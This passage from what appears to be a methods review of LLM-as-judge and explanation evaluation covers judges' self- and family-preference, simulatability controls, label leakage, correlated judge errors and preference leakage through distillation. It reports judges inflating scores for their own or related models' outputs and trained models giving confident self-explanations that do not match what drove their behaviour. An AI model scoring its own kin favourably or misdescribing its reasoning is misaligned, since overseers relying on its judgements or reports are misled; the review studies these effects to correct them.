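The column contrast has no standard outside the panel. With only two families, it gives both judges the same number regardless of which one is partial, because any support a judge does not give to one candidate goes to the other candidate.

Chen and colleagues compare each judge with an outside "gold judgement" pooled from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate those answers get under the gold judgement. For example, in a contest between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, and Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The gold judgement gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, with a DBG score of −2.2 points, while Llama favoured its own by 4.5 points. Comparing the two judges only with each other would suggest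 a small preference by Qwen for its own answers.

The method assumes that the three reference models' biases are small or cancel out. As a check, people compared 100 pairs of answers and agreed with the gold judgement on 74. But both answers in each pair came from Llama models, so the check could not show whether the reference models treat different families equally.

A judge can also get a high DBG score through poor judgement rather than self-preference. In another of the study's contests, the gold judgement gave Llama-3.1-70B only 7.6% of wins. If Llama had judged that contest by picking winners at random, it would have given itself 50% and had a DBG score of 42.4 points without any self-preference. The smallest judge in the study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7. The researchers conclude that larger models favour themselves less, but small models may simply be poor at identifying the better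 answer. Testing each judge on pairs that include none of its own answers would help to separate poor judgement from self-preference.

### Regression with human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human scores as the standard. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three people rated each answer on the relevant aspects of quality, and the same nine models served as judges. The heart of their regression is

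judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + self-preference + family preference + noise

The self-preference term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when another model in its family did. This separates two effects that many studies combine. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and self-preference is 0.25. For two answers with a human score of 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

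Claude and GPT judges favoured models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Awuni and colleagues did find a preference in Llama, though it was the smallest of the four, and they tested a later Llama version on pairwise comparisons. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found small effects, but the models' average scores were also close together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and self-preference was about as large as that difference.

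This approach depends on reliable human scores. When they are noisy, the regression corrects too little for quality, and the preference terms include some of a strong model's real advantage. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28, partly because most scores were high. The regression also assumes that people and judges treat features such as length the same way when scoring. A judge that scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers, will appear to favour itself. In the study, controlling for length barely changed the estimates, and replacing the human scores with the average from judges outside the family gave similar results.

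### A single indicator for related models

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler regression that needs no human scores. It tested how models respond to prompts that involve risks to children, with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. The regression used the judge, the model that wrote the response, and whether the two belonged to the same family to predict whether the judge would call the response unacceptable. The same-family coefficient was −0.350, which lowers the odds of an unacceptable verdict by about 30%. For a response that would otherwise have a 50% chance of that verdict, the chance falls to about 41%.

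The raw failure rates for each judge showed no strong pattern of self-preference. The regression could detect the effect because it accounted for each judge's strictness and each model's quality. The ranking of the models stayed much the same.

The regression seems to have included only five response models, and the only one from each judge's family was the judge itself. If so, the coefficient measures self-preference, not how a Claude judge would treat a different Claude model. The regression also fits a single coefficient for all three judges, so if one judge favoured itself and another underrated itself, the coefficient would average the two effects.

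### Comparison with the other judges

Judges can differ in whether they favour their own output. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five models sort types of merchant into five levels of payment risk and write a rationale for each level. All five then scored the rationales from 0 to 10, and the paper compared each model's score for its own rationales with the average from the other four judges. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored their own rationales below that average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored theirs above it.

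Like the column contrast, this comparison holds the candidate fixed. But the scores here are ratings rather than shares of a fixed total, so the judge's general severity still affects the result. Subtracting each judge's average score from all its scores first removes that effect. The table shows the published scores compared with this correction, and also compares the uncorrected scores with those of 26 payment experts.

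| Judge | Score for its own rationales | Minus other judges' average | The same, with severity removed | Minus experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | +0.77 | +0.50 | +1.14 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | +0.71 | +0.46 | +1.03 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.79 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.08 | −0.31 | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | −0.33 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Most of the apparent self-criticism disappears, since GPT-5.1 and Claude judged every model strictly. Gemini and Grok still favoured themselves by about half a point. The small negative values that remain mean little, because each model wrote only one set of rationales and three of the 25 published scores differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points from the average of their criterion scores.

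Wang and colleagues also repeated the scoring with the writers' names hidden. Every deviation kept its sign, and on average the deviations shrank by about a quarter. This suggests that visible names only partly explain Gemini's and Grok's high self-scores. The result is less informative about GPT-5.1 and Claude, because a strict judge remains strict whether or not it sees the names.

The experts' scores show a weakness in using other judges as the standard. The experts gave GPT-5.1's rationales an average of 8.81, almost the same as the 8.80 GPT-5.1 gave itself, while the other four judges averaged about 9.14. GPT-5.1 seemed to underrate its own rationales only because the other judges overrated them by the experts' standard.

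Peer consensus fails as a standard when the peers share an error. If all five judges, including the writer, overrate a fluent rationale by the same amount, every deviation is zero and the method misses the error. In this study, the language models gave scores that were on average 0.46 points higher than the experts'.

### Preferences that do not follow family lines

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to image captions. They had twelve multimodal models caption 4,500 images and score all the captions. They put each judge's average scores on a common scale, then rescaled the scores that each model's captions received from the different judges. Every model scored its own captions higher than this adjusted average.

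The result measures how unusual a judge's opinion of its own captions is among the 12 judges, not how many points the judge adds. If the others nearly agree, a small difference in the raw scores can become a large one after rescaling. The first step also treats a compressed range of scores as only a difference of scale.

Koyama and colleagues found that models in some families favoured each other's captions, and suggest reused components and overlapping training data as the cause. But they also found preferences between families, such as DeepSeek-VL2 favouring captions by GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B favouring those by Phi-3.5-Vision. A researcher who checks only same-family pairs would miss both, so the whole table of judges and candidates is worth inspecting, with family as a first guess about where the large interactions will be.

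### From answers to explanations

Most of this evidence comes from judges scoring chat replies, summaries, safety responses and captions. The merchant study is the closest to a test of judging explanations, because its judges scored written rationales. But they rated qualities such as accuracy, clarity and completeness, and nobody tested whether a rationale described how the model had actually assigned its risk levels.

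Family preference could be larger or smaller for explanations. Two narratives written from the same SHAP values have much the same content, so a judge may give more weight to wording, where familiarity seems to matter. But a judge that can see the SHAP values can check the narratives against them, which leaves less room for preference. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favoured their own output even on questions that a program could answer, so showing the judge the SHAP values may not be enough.

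Subtracting 6.7 points from a Qwen judge's score for a Qwen narrative would therefore be guesswork. A pilot can measure the preference instead. For the loan decisions, two models from each of several families could write narratives from the same SHAP values, and one of the two would also be that family's judge. Every judge would score every narrative. The researcher would subtract each judge's average from its scores, then compare the results with the other judges' for the same narratives, first for those the judge wrote and then for those the other model in its family wrote. The first comparison estimates self-preference and the second estimates family preference. Human ratings of a sample would help to show whether the same-family judge or the rest of the panel was more accurate.

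## Testing explanations by prediction

A prediction test scores each forecast as right or wrong, so the judge's taste doesn't affect the score. For example, a Claude model might read a loan narrative written by another Claude model and predict the random forest's decision. Its score would depend only on whether the prediction matched that decision.

The predictor's model family can still affect the result. A predictor from the same family as the explained model may predict its answers without any explanation, since the two learned from similar data and may make similar mistakes. A predictor from the explainer's family may understand the explainer's phrasing better than other readers would. Any predictor may also ignore the explanation.

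A simple model shows what each of these does to the simulatability gain. Suppose every question has a yes/no answer, and the predictor is right with probability a when it has no explanation. The explanation points to the right answer with probability r. The predictor follows it in a fraction f of cases and relies on its own judgement in the rest. Then

accuracy with the explanation = (1 − f) × a + f × r

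simulatability gain = f × (r − a)

Suppose an explanation is right 70% of the time (r) and the predictor follows it half the time (f). If the predictor's accuracy without the explanation (a) is 60%, it rises to 65%, but if it is 80%, it falls to 75%. If f is zero, the gain is zero however good the explanation is. A predictor from the same family as the explained model may have a higher a, which reduces the gain. A predictor from the same family as the explainer may have a higher f, or a higher r if it can use hints that others can't. Real predictors are more selective than this calculation assumes, because they can reject an explanation that looks wrong.

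### The same cases without the explanation

The simulatability gain already includes the basic control, which is a matched run with the same predictor, cases and prompt but without the explanation. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) subtract the accuracy of such a run when they test written explanations in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

In the study by Poché and colleagues, some prompts contain only a task description and an explanation, while others also contain 20 example texts with the explained model's predictions. The study therefore has two matching baselines, one with examples and one without. Comparing a prompt that has both an explanation and examples to the baseline without examples would credit the explanation with whatever the predictor learned from the examples.

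The matched run also keeps researchers from mistaking a related predictor's higher accuracy for a larger benefit from the explanation. Suppose a predictor from the explained model's family goes from 85% to 90% with an explanation, and an unrelated one goes from 65% to 78%. The explanation added 5 points for the related predictor and 13 for the unrelated one, partly because the related predictor had less room to improve. A normalised gain accounts for this by dividing each gain by the remaining room for improvement.

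It is uncertain how well an explained model's relatives can predict its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the closest possible relative, the explained model itself. Their method finds odd behaviour in a language model's responses and edits the prompt to see what causes it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a short program and misstated the range of numbers that a function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the function's parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", it made the error in only one of 30.

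Each such experiment yields a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge these claims, with separate training for claims about the model's own behaviour and claims about the other model's. With the same amount of training data, neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. In a related test, Qwen3-8B showed no useful knowledge of itself without this training. The researchers asked whether its verdict on a personal dispute would change if they removed the user's stated opinion, and it answered yes almost every time.

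These results count against assuming that same-family models have a large advantage, but they don't rule one out. Karvonen and colleagues note that an earlier study found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task. A matched run measures any advantage, whatever its cause.

### Shuffled and borrowed explanations

Subtracting the matched run still credits the explanation with whatever any text of that kind would do, such as hinting at the sort of answer to expect. A shuffled run measures this. Each case gets an explanation that the same explainer wrote for a different case, and the gain splits into two parts:

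gain = (accuracy with its own explanation − accuracy with a shuffled one) + (accuracy with a shuffled one − accuracy with none)

Only the first difference depends on the content of the particular explanation. The researcher should swap explanations only between cases with the same original answer. Otherwise a refused applicant's case may be paired with an explanation of an acceptance, which would mislead the predictor and make the first difference too large.

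Shuffled text keeps the explainer's style, so the first difference excludes any benefit that a related predictor gets from style alone. It still includes any benefit from that predictor's better grasp of the content, which only a comparison with unrelated predictors can reveal.

Hong and Roth ran a version of this control with irrelevant evidence. Their explained models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the predictor forecast the answer to a second question about the same passage. One type of explanation quoted the sentence that most influenced the first answer, according to an attribution method. For Llama-3-8B, quoting this sentence produced a gain of 16.9 points. Quoting a random sentence in the same template produced a gain of 4.5 points on average, so about a quarter of the gain did not depend on the attribution method.

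Another option is to use an explanation that a different model wrote for the same question. Hong and Roth did this for step-by-step reasoning, with GPT-5-mini as the predictor throughout. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Model whose answer GPT-5-mini predicts | With Llama's reasoning | With Mistral's reasoning | With Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
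| Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning worked best for predicting its answers, but it beat the better of the other two models' reasoning by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. The average gain was 21.5 points with a model's own reasoning and 19.6 points, about nine-tenths as much, with reasoning from a model that had no part in producing the answer. Reasoning that fits several models can still be true of each of them. But for the claim that Llama's reasoning reveals something particular to Llama, the relevant figure is a few points rather than 24.

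### Explanations that give the answer away

In the simplest prediction test, the predictor forecasts the output that the explanation is about, so a narrative that begins "Your application was refused because..." gives away the answer. Hase and colleagues call this label leakage. They detect it by checking whether the predictor can name the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input.

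Throwing out leaking explanations would leave very little. By this test, explanations that people wrote for two standard datasets leaked about 85% and 97% of the time. Hase and colleagues instead calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and give the two results equal weight:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

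Suppose 900 of 1,000 loan narratives leak and produce a gain of 20 points, while the other 100 don't leak and produce a gain of −4 points. The ordinary gain is 17.6 points, but the adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is 8. Equal weighting makes the adjusted gain noisier when one group is small. If 97% of the narratives leaked, the remaining 30 would carry half the weight.

Whether an explanation leaks the answer also depends on the predictor, because one from the explainer's family might recognise the answer in a phrase that means little to others. A study that compares predictors should therefore sort the explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups once, preferably with a model from outside the families it is comparing, and use the same groups for every predictor.

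When the predictor forecasts the answer to a second question, it already has the first answer, so an explanation that repeats that answer does no harm. An explanation causes a problem when it supplies facts that the predictor should have had anyway. The prompts that Hong and Roth print contain both questions and the first answer, but not the Wikipedia passage that the explained model was given. An explanation that quotes or discusses the passage therefore gives the predictor information about the passage as well as about the model.

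In one of their examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed 1890. Given a rationale stating that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Anyone with the passage could have worked that out without a rationale.

This would help explain why a random sentence was useful and why borrowed reasoning worked so well. Another of Hong and Roth's experiments fits this account. They trained a small Qwen model to imitate each explained model's answers, with or without its explanations as extra training material, and then tested it with the passage in view. The quoted sentences now made almost no difference (−1.0 to 0.2 points). Llama's step-by-step reasoning still added 15.3 points, so leakage from the passage probably doesn't account for all of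 its value. But learning from explanations in training differs from reading them in a prompt, so repeating the original test with the passage included in both runs would be a cleaner check.

### Predictors that bypass the explanation

A predictor may also not need the explanation because it can solve the underlying task itself. Poché and colleagues tested this with four predictors: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The explained models were small text classifiers, one for each of six datasets covering occupations, news topics, film reviews and emotions. In each trial, the predictor could study 20 texts with the classifier's predictions before guessing what the classifier would predict for 20 new ones. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them.

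They tested attributions for the words in the study texts, written rationales for the classifier's predictions on those texts, and concept explanations, which listed words for each of the classifier's internal components and showed which classes it supported.

The predictor was never given an explanation of a text it had to make a prediction about. The concept explanations came in three prompt versions, from a bare list for each class to a version with examples and details for each study text.

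| Predictor | Concepts | Attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Better in all three versions | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Better in two of three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Phi-4 | Better in all three versions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worse in two of three | Worse | Worse |

The table counts only statistically significant differences from the matched baseline, and the improvements among them were small. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, average scores were between 0.64 and 0.68 with every kind of prompt, and concept explanations usually added one to three points. Llama did best with examples and no explanation. No type of explanation kept its advantage across all predictors and datasets.

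Several findings suggest that the predictors were mostly classifying the texts themselves. With only the task description and class names, and no information about the classifier, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A predictor that always gave the correct label would score only 0.5, because the classifier was wrong half the time. To reach 0.7, a predictor must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Models evidently can make the same errors without belonging to the same family, perhaps because they misclassify the same ambiguous texts. For instance, a surgeon's biography that mostly describes a clinic could look like a physician's to almost any model.

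On film reviews from IMDB, the predictors failed in the opposite way. They matched the correct label more than 90% of the time in the prompts without examples, but across all prompts they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. They could tell whether a review was favourable, so they predicted the right answer even where the classifier had given the wrong one. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier, even when they would disagree with it, generally lowered the scores.

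The quality of the explanation also had surprisingly little effect on the score. To distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a component with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods averaged 0.712 on these occupations.

Poché and colleagues do not conclude that the predictors never used the explanations. The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a predictor's own judgement is less reliable. They recommend using tasks with similarly hard distinctions and including many cases in which the explained model is wrong.

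In the study's one same-family pairing, Qwen3.5-2B wrote the rationales and Qwen3.5-9B was one of the predictors. The results for this pairing did not stand out. The Qwen predictor did slightly worse with the rationales than without them, and neither Gemma nor Phi gained reliably from them. The Qwen predictor scored higher with Qwen3.5-2B's rationales than with Llama-3.2-3B's in 57% of comparisons, but the average difference was only 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.38). This is weak evidence about family effects in general. If predictors hardly use the rationales, f is close to zero, and a same-family predictor's better understanding of them would barely affect its score. The study also compared the two rationale writers only with the Qwen predictor, so it can't show whether a Llama predictor would have scored higher with the Llama rationales.

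### Hidden labels and cancelled changes

Researchers can hide class names behind labels such as "Class_0" to stop predictors from classifying the texts themselves, but Poché and colleagues showed that explanations can then leak the names. They tested an explanation that gave only the class name as the concept, pairing "Class_0" with "surgeon", for example. It contained no information about how the classifier decides. When the class names were visible, it scored within 0.002 of no explanation. When they were hidden, it scored 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. Any test that hides class names should include a baseline like this, because a method that can't beat it may only be helping the predictor decode the labels.

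Helpful and harmful changes to forecasts can cancel, so a gain near zero doesn't prove that the predictor ignored the explanation. Counting the changed forecasts shows which happened. In Hong and Roth's test on Llama, attributions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten corrected 57 forecasts, made 37 wrong, and left 1,110 no better or worse. Step-by-step reasoning corrected 332 and made 43 wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether prompt edits would change Gemma-3-27B's behaviour, with and without descriptions of Gemma's internal activity. Claude clearly used the descriptions, but they had almost no effect on its overall accuracy. They made it more inclined to answer that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that did change the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% for those that did not.

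### How a predictor's strength can reverse the result

If the gain is f × (r − a), the same explanation can help a weak predictor and harm a strong one.

 

Karvonen and colleagues observed this. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own odd behaviour, using reports that listed likely causes and the prompt edits that had confirmed them or ruled them out. Five predictors, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether particular edits would change the behaviour, once from the transcript alone and once with the model's explanation as well.

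Explanations from the untrained models were no help. Explanations from the trained models helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate. The study would have concluded that training improved the explanations if Gemma-3-12B had been the only predictor, and that training made them worse if Opus 4.8 had been.

The researchers blame confident, specific claims that were often wrong. In the test with personal disputes, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion as a reason for its verdict in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected the verdict and in 82% of those where it had not. Unreliable explanations can still help a weak predictor if its own guesses are worse, but they make a strong predictor less accurate when it relies on them instead of its own better forecasts.

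A family advantage probably did not cause this pattern. A Claude Opus model wrote the reports that Qwen3-8B learned from, so a family advantage should have helped Opus 4.8 use the explanations. The pattern was the same when Qwen3.5-397B learned from its own investigations. But Gemma-3-12B and Opus 4.8 differ in family as well as strength, so comparing a small and a large model from the same family would be a better test.

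Explanations don't always help weak predictors. In the study by Poché and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was the weakest of the four predictors and the only one that did worse with explanations. It may have misinterpreted them or failed to follow the task in a longer prompt. The researchers mention that one could dismiss its results as a failure of the predictor, which would make the remaining results much more consistent. Researchers excluding weak predictors should set the minimum standard before seeing the gains, or the panel's results will appear to agree more than they did.

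Changing the predictor can alter how much the methods appear to differ, even when neither predictor is obviously too weak. The table gives the gains, in percentage points, for all six types of explanation that Hong and Roth tested on Llama-3-8B with both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

| Explanation of Llama's answer | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 17.9 |
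| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

No method overtakes another when DeepSeek-R1 replaces GPT-5-mini as the predictor, but quoting a sentence helps much less relative to giving the reasoning. With GPT-5-mini, the quoted sentence produced about 70% of the gain that the reasoning did, and adding a single word to the sentence halved its gain. With DeepSeek-R1, the sentence produced about a fifth of the reasoning's gain, and the extra word made no difference.

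The two predictors also disagreed about when the explained model would decline to answer. With the rewritten attributions, they agreed in only 17% of cases, largely because DeepSeek-R1 predicted "no answer" far more often. The missing passage may have contributed, since each predictor had to choose whether to guess about a text it wasn't given.

The matched run measures how well each predictor does on its own, so a researcher can compare same-family and cross-family predictors of similar strength. The same material may still affect their accuracy differently. Karvonen and colleagues gave the descriptions of Gemma's internal activity to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as Opus 4.8, partly because Claude models had also produced the test data. They scored the predictors by how often a true claim received a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. From the transcript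 alone, the three scored between 0.79 and 0.82. With the descriptions, GPT-5.5 and Opus lost less than 0.01, while Gemini fell from 0.793 to 0.654. A researcher who used only Gemini would have concluded that the descriptions were harmful, although they made almost no difference to the other two predictors.

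## Choosing the models for the panel

A panel improves on a single model only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges all approve a loan narrative that names the wrong feature, averaging their scores does not correct the error.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for mixed panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Most evaluations at the time used a single large model, such as GPT-4, as the judge. Verga and colleagues instead used three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The models checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. On one set of questions, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less.

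But Haiku alone scored 0.749, and GPT-4 reached 0.725 when told not to overthink, so pooling the three verdicts accounted for little of the panel's lead. Verga and colleagues left the choice of panel members to future work.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose N judges score the same items. A judge's error on an item is its score minus the correct score. Assume that every judge's errors have the same variance, σ², and that the errors of any two judges have the same correlation, r. The panel's error is the mean of the N errors. Its variance includes N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

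variance of the panel's error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

With n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel:

effective number of judges = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 3/2 = 1.5 independent judges. At a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to 3/1.2 = 2.5. As the panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so no panel can be equivalent to more than two independent judges at a correlation of 0.5, or ten at 0.1. Both correlations are only illustrations.

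The formula covers only errors that vary from item to item. If every judge adds half a point to every score, the correlations stay the same, so the effective number doesn't reflect the error.

### Shared errors and plain agreement

Judges can also agree because they are right. Two independent judges that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. So a high agreement rate is not a reason to drop either judge.

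*RoPoLL* (2026) shows how easily correlation between judges' scores is confused with correlation between their errors. It reports average correlations of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 between the scores of 13 judges on three datasets, and from these derives ceilings of about 2.0, 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges. Judges that all recognise good answers will have highly correlated scores even if their errors are independent, so the ceilings may be too low.

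Measuring errors requires correct answers. In a prediction test, these are the explained model's recorded decisions. For judges, the researcher needs a sample with human labels. The researcher then marks each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and calculates the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. If the study compares two explanation methods, the relevant error is the error in the difference between their scores, because an error that affects both methods equally cancels out.

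Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure for multiple-choice questions that also distinguishes between different wrong answers. It measures *functional similarity*, which is similarity in what models output rather than in how they are built:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

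Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the judges would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two judges agree on 75% of questions with four options. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.65, and the similarity is 0.28. If each is right only half the time, chance agreement is 0.33 and the similarity is 0.63. The same agreement rate is much stronger evidence of shared mistakes in the second case. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, but it can also be computed from their answers alone.

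Goel and colleagues used it to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to more similar models, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

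A judge from a different family can still be lenient toward an explainer that shares its mistakes, a problem related to family preference. The similarity between judges and explainers is therefore worth checking, as well as the similarity among judges.

### How correlated judges' errors are

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that 100 people chose most often. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. The first five were equivalent to 1.96 independent judges on average, and the other four added only 0.22.

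All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

Hard items can make judges' errors look correlated, because every judge tends to get them wrong. To check this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so how hard the items were for people explained little of the original correlation. Items that are hard only for language models could still explain more.

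The table compares panels from three studies. The correlations for the 32 judges are calculated from the effective numbers in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026).

| Study and task | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 1.99 | 2.3 |
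| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, choosing the better of two answers | 10 | 0.21 | 3.51 | 4.9 |
| Li, Yu and Li, sentence pairs (first set) | 32 | 0.49 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| Li, Yu and Li, sentence pairs (second set) | 32 | 0.43 | 2.23 | 2.3 |

The 32 judges came from ten developers and included recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but they provided about as much evidence as Kohli's nine. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found much lower error correlations among ten judges with downloadable weights, even though its task came from the same benchmark as Kohli's second task. Error correlations therefore depend on both the panel and the task, and none of these tasks involved judging explanations.

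The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li measured how closely the judges' split of votes matched the split among 100 people. By this measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. Doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would raise that number by about 0.1 at most.

### What a shared family adds

Family was a poor guide to shared mistakes on Kohli's sentence pairs. The correlation between judges' errors was only 0.047 higher for judges from the same developer than for judges from different developers. The three pairs of judges with the most correlated errors were all from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number from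 2.18 to 1.93.

Kohli found a larger difference, 0.109, when judges chose between two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had predicted that errors on the same kind of task would be more correlated within families, but found a difference of −0.078.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models by reusing results from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected at random.

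The researchers then estimated how much each shared characteristic contributed to models' agreement on errors. On Helm, coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5.5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing an architecture added 7.6, and accuracy added about 1.4. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both leaderboards. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, even though they compared each model only with those from other developers.

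A panel of the best model from each developer may have more correlated errors than one that includes a few slightly weaker models. Coming from different families is only weak evidence that models' errors are independent, though a shared family is still a reason to suspect shared errors.

### Relations that the brand name hides

A developer can *distil* another company's model (train a new model to imitate its output) or mix text from that model into other training data. Language models also learn from large, overlapping collections of web text. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two models.

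*Preference leakage* occurs when a judge favours a model because that model learned from text written by the judge or a related model. To produce it deliberately, Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged the GPT-trained copy against the Gemini-trained copy.

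Their score compares how often the two judges pick each copy. If each judge gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gave that student only 40%, the score would be 20%. The score was 27.9% with the Qwen copies and 23.6% with the Mistral copies. GPT-4o clearly preferred the Mistral model that had learned from its answers, even though by brand it is an outside judge for any Mistral model. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the teachers and judges, the scores were close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%.

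The preference also persisted when one of the trained Mistral models wrote the training answers for a new Mistral model, with a score of 19% to 22%. Mixing in other training data weakened the preference in proportion, but the researchers found no share of related text below which it disappeared. Showing the model four sample answers in its prompt, without training, produced no such preference (−2.7%). This is somewhat reassuring for studies that give their explainer a few examples written by another model.

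Asking the judges to pick out their own students' answers would not have exposed the relationship, because they recognised them at about the rate expected by chance. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Commercial models learn from many sources, so their preferences may be weaker than those in this experiment. But developers seldom publish their training data, so it is hard to rule out a similar relationship between commercial models.

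Several methods test whether one model descends from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) divides them into watermarks, which a developer builds into a model in advance, and fingerprints, which rely on traits the model already has. A researcher choosing a panel can usually use only fingerprints.

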